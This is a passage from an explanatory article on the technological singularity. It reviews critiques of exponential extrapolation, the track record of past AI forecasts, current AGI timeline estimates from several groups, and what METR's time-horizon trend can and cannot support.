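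Language models have weakened both sides' arguments. Developers built them without scanning brains and still can't explain in detail how they reach an answer, so the slow progress of neuroscience did not hold developers back as Allen and Greaves expected. Kurzweil's preferred route did not produce these systems either, although in 2001 he had listed another possibility, training huge neural networks and having them read the world's literature. The complexity brake could still apply to abilities that more data and computing power cannot produce.

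### S-shaped curves and Walsh's doubts

The physicist Theodore Modis objected to the extrapolation itself in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, and that growth that looks exponential is the early part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens.

Exponential growth and an S-curve are hard to tell apart early on. When a quantity following the standard S-curve reaches 1% of its ceiling, it is only about 1% below the exponential it seemed to follow at the start. At 10% of the ceiling it is still only 10% below, which is easy to miss in noisy data. At half the ceiling, the exponential forecast is double the actual value.

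Kurzweil had already accepted that each technology follows an S-curve. He argued that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced individual transistors. Computing had gone through five such technologies by 2001, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. This record makes another replacement plausible, but no law guarantees one. The figures since 2005 don't fully support either man, because growth has neither levelled off nor kept speeding up.

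In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh accepts that machines may reach and pass human intelligence, but denies that runaway growth in intelligence has to follow. He argues that human ability is only one point on a long scale and sees no reason why passing it should start such growth. Like other critics, he also points to diminishing returns and doubts that skill at many tasks brings skill at self-improvement.

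Walsh adds that faster computers help little in solving some of the hardest problems exactly. If finding the best solution for *n* items takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. But people don't solve such problems exactly either, and a machine could outdo them with better approximations, as chess programs do without working out perfect play. Walsh's arguments show that the singularity is not inevitable, but they don't establish a date after which one could conclude that it will never come.

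### The record of past predictions

Critics have long suspected that forecasters choose dates they can hope to see. Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who had noticed it among her colleagues, and the journalist Joel Garreau. The leading advocates fit the pattern. Good turned 84 in 2000. In 2030, Moravec will turn 82, and Vinge, who died in 2024, would have turned 86. Kurzweil will turn 97 in 2045. He also predicts that between 2029 and 2035 medicine will start to add a year of life expectancy every year, which would greatly improve his chances of living to 2045.

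Four people are too few to establish a law, but Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea on a larger sample in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Among 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 onwards, they found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each to a single year and compared it with the year the forecaster could expect to die. The predictions did not cluster just before that year, so the idea fails as a general rule.

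Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the forecasters placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after their own prediction. Experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts, and recent forecasts looked much like older ones that had already failed. The economist Quiggin makes the same point in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026): "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

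AI Impacts corrected and re-analysed the data in 2015 and found that researchers working specifically on human-level AI gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers. Expertise did make a difference, though possibly because optimists choose that speciality. People who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to give dates about a decade earlier than people who answer a survey, which partly explains the field's reputation for wild optimism. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 specialists in 1972, their median estimate for human-level machines was 50 years.

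If a forecast is always twenty years away, its date moves back by a year every year. Moravec's early dates moved back even faster, from ten years away in 1974 to about forty years away in the mid-1980s. Kurzweil's date of 2029 has not moved and is now three years away. It may still be wrong, but unlike most forecasts in the collection, it can soon be checked.

### Current forecasts and their definitions

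The dates people give today range from 2027 to the next century. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in spring 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, has questions on a weaker and a stronger form of general AI, and its dates here are from July 2026. OpenAI has announced a target for its own research.

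| Source | Date | What is supposed to happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, scenario | 2027 | AI overtakes the best programmers in the spring and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year |
| OpenAI, target | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher that can carry out larger projects by itself |
| Metaculus, weaker question | August 2028 | One system passes a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a video game |
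| Metaculus, stronger question | October 2032 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car and does very well on tests of knowledge and programming |
| AI Impacts survey, tasks | 2047 | An even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation |
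| AI Impacts survey, occupations | 2116 | An even chance that machines can fully take over every occupation |

These entries differ in kind as well as in date. A company's target shows what it hopes to achieve, and several contributors to the *AI 2027* scenario thought later dates were more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. The table's date of 2050 is their median if that happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, half of 80%, and their unconditional median is later.

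Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. The same website gives dates four years apart for its two questions, and the stronger one requires a dexterous robot. A forecast for the weaker question is also partly a forecast of when someone will choose to run a single system through all the tests.

The survey of AI researchers has a much larger gap, of 69 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The researchers seem to have answered differently because they pictured different things when they read the questions, which suggests that they didn't have a firm date in mind. Wording matters less among the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 2047, and experts gave 2050 under the same definition.

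Metaculus forecasters expect a system that can build a model car to arrive 18 years earlier than the Institute's experts expect one that excels at office work. The Institute's higher standard, which covers every office occupation, explains only part of the gap. The two groups probably also disagree about how fast AI is improving. The Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

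### What METR's trend can support

METR has measured the pace of AI progress directly on a set of tasks, mostly in software. Its researchers time skilled people on the tasks and give the same tasks to AI systems. From a system's successes and failures, they estimate the length of task it completes half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. This was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026.

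The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated 89 days when measuring from 2024 and about 196 days when measuring from 2019. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and the AI Futures Project are a little over four months.

These rates can be extrapolated in the same way as Kurzweil's curve. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Counting from March 2026, AI systems would reach that level in January 2027 at the fastest of these rates, in spring 2027 if the doubling time is four months, and in January 2028 at the slowest. A working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, which gives dates from late 2027 to late 2029. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, but with a four-month doubling time, a 20% reduction moves the dates by only about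 six weeks. As with Kurzweil's curve, an error in the starting level matters much less than an error in the rate.

The trend therefore supports a forecast that AI systems will handle much longer software tasks within a year or two, but it doesn't support a date for superintelligence. A system with a 50% horizon of a month still fails half the month-long tasks, and horizons at 80% success are much shorter. METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success, which much research lacks.

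METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its collection has too few long tasks. Adding them is slow, since someone has to spend a month on a month-long task to measure how long it takes. If horizons are doubling every four months, the best systems' horizons will grow by almost a fifth during that month.
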